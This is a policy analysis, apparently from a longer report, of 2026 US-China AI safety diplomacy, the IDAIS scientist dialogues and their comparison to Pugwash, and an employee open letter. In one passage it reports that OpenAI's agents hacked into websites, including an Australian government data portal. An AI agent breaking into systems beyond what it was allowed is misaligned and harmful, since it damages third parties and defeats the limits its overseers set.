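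Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Such an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret, since "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once.

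The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before they met, Washington had announced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. The safety talks continued alongside the chip dispute.

The next official AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the two sides should put on the agenda next in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place as planned.

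### Influence or coincidence?

Several official plans resemble the scientists' earlier requests. The Venice signatories recommended incident reporting in 2024, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel in 2026. The scientists also wanted developers to test models before release, and Bessent named such testing as a subject for the dialogue.

There is some evidence that officials paid attention. Chinese officials took part in the Beijing meeting, which Hi-Network, summarizing a *Financial Times* report, interprets as tacit support. The organizers say that officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. Ya-Qin Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in drawing up policies and regulations, but he helped found the dialogues and did not name a policy.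 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements in a footnote. This suggests that someone at the agency knew of the statements, but it does not show that they influenced a government decision.

Influence on government is easier to imagine in China. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. Participants like these can take an idea to officials without waiting for an invitation, as Soviet delegates to Pugwash could. Their signatures show that they accepted the statement, but not that they persuaded anyone in government.

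In the United States, there is little sign that the scientists' ideas reached the people who made the decision. Li's essay describes unofficial dialogues and mainstream security policy as largely separate professional worlds. It also suggests that an official framework for AI cooperation might not emerge under Trump, but he agreed to one that same year. If the unofficial talks had helped produce the agreement, someone who followed them closely should have been less surprised by it.

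A simpler explanation is that officials could have arrived at the idea in response to events, without reading the Venice statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which raised security concerns, changed the administration's attitude. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. These events gave both governments a reason to want an incident channel, and the nuclear hotline was a familiar precedent.

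The agreement on nuclear weapons is a useful test because it doesn't match the IDAIS agenda. The Beijing red lines cover AI that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, whereas Biden and Xi agreed about who controls existing weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which dealt with national security, are a more plausible source. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting but don't identify an idea or a person that passed from the talks to the meeting.

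The scientists' best claim may therefore be that they had proposals ready when governments became interested. In Haas's theory, experts also play this role, but only when leaders ask for their advice, and there is no public record that Trump or Xi did.

### Is Pugwash the right model?

Gardels places IDAIS in the tradition of Pugwash, which he credits with influencing treaties from the partial test ban to the ABM Treaty. The Project Syndicate commentary called for a worldwide group that would include ethicists and humanitarians as well as scientists. A larger group might give an agreement more legitimacy. But Soviet scientists seem to have changed their minds about missile defense mainly in small meetings with Americans, and a worldwide assembly would have less time for such conversations.

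IDAIS also differs from the Pugwash meetings of the 1960s, where the Americans had skeptical colleagues to persuade. Most people who sign IDAIS statements seem to arrive already worried about AI, so one can't tell from their agreement how many other researchers in either country share their view. Talks might change more minds if the organizers invited influential skeptics, but the group would then find it harder to agree on a statement.

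Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed that each country pursue AI safety in parallel. A government can require its own companies to test their models without trusting the other government or getting anyone permission to travel. Each country also benefits from the other's safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon protects people everywhere. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Better safeguards on Kimi would make Americans safer even if Washington promised nothing in return.

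China already does some of this work. Sheehan has pointed to Chinese technical guidance that openly assesses the weaknesses of Chinese models, and in September 2026 the authorities released a third version of their AI safety framework. Parallel efforts work less well against a risk that comes from racing. A company that delays a model for six months bears all the losses from waiting, while a rival that doesn't wait may release an equally dangerous one. Preventing this requires some assurance about what the other side will do, which neither country can provide alone.

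Safety talks may also leak useful knowledge. A researcher who explains how to test whether a model can attack a power grid may reveal how capable the model is, and a better method of controlling agents can also make them more useful. Chow quotes former American officials who support the talks because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, but Chinese participants can learn the same things about the United States. The concern has some basis, since China's nuclear scientists apparently used what they knew of arms control to finish their tests in time.

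IDAIS probably poses little risk of this kind, because most participants are professors, officials or policy researchers who don't have access to unreleased models. For the same reason, they can't tell the other side much about what those models can do. Inviting more company researchers would make the talks more informative but also riskier. A sensible compromise would be to discuss how to test for a danger without sharing results for particular models.

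The Chinese government may also find the talks useful as propaganda. Chinese diplomats already call for "true multilateralism" in AI governance, while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". A statement by eminent scientists in favor of international oversight makes China look like the responsible side, regardless of what its companies do. Western researchers also have to ask whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent opinion or the government's position, as Li acknowledges. But a proposal isn't bad just because a government can use it for propaganda. The Beijing red lines would restrict Chinese companies too, and Zhipu's chief executive signed them.

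The shortage of company researchers is a harder objection to answer. Some Soviet physicists close to Pugwash ran major state programs. Bengio and Yao know the science, but they can't inspect an unreleased OpenAI or DeepSeek model or order a company to stop training one. Gardels recognizes the problem when he writes that investment and national security concerns have moved AI development into the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thinks scientists who understand the technology and don't profit from it can still act as a counterweight.

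The organizers have tried to reach companies by arranging meetings with Chinese executives in Beijing and Shanghai. They report no similar meetings with the heads of American companies. Red lines will affect what companies build only if their executives are persuaded to observe them or governments compel them to.

### Employees speak for themselves

In July 2026, AI researchers tried another form of pressure, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Company employees who sign such a letter have current technical knowledge that most IDAIS participants lack. Acting together also gives them some protection, because an employer can dismiss one critic more easily than many.

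An open letter is collective action, but it is a transnational tie only if people in both countries take part. This matters when a letter asks companies to slow down, because American executives can reply that doing so would only help their Chinese competitors. A matching letter from researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba would weaken that reply, though it wouldn't prove that either company would slow down.

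It is unclear whether anyone in China answered the July letter. Researchers at Chinese companies would have good reason to keep quiet, especially if they need official approval to travel. The Chinese government did respond to other American warnings that September, after a former Anthropic researcher said that AI developers seriously feared the technology could kill humanity. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to play the main role and did not offer to slow Chinese development.
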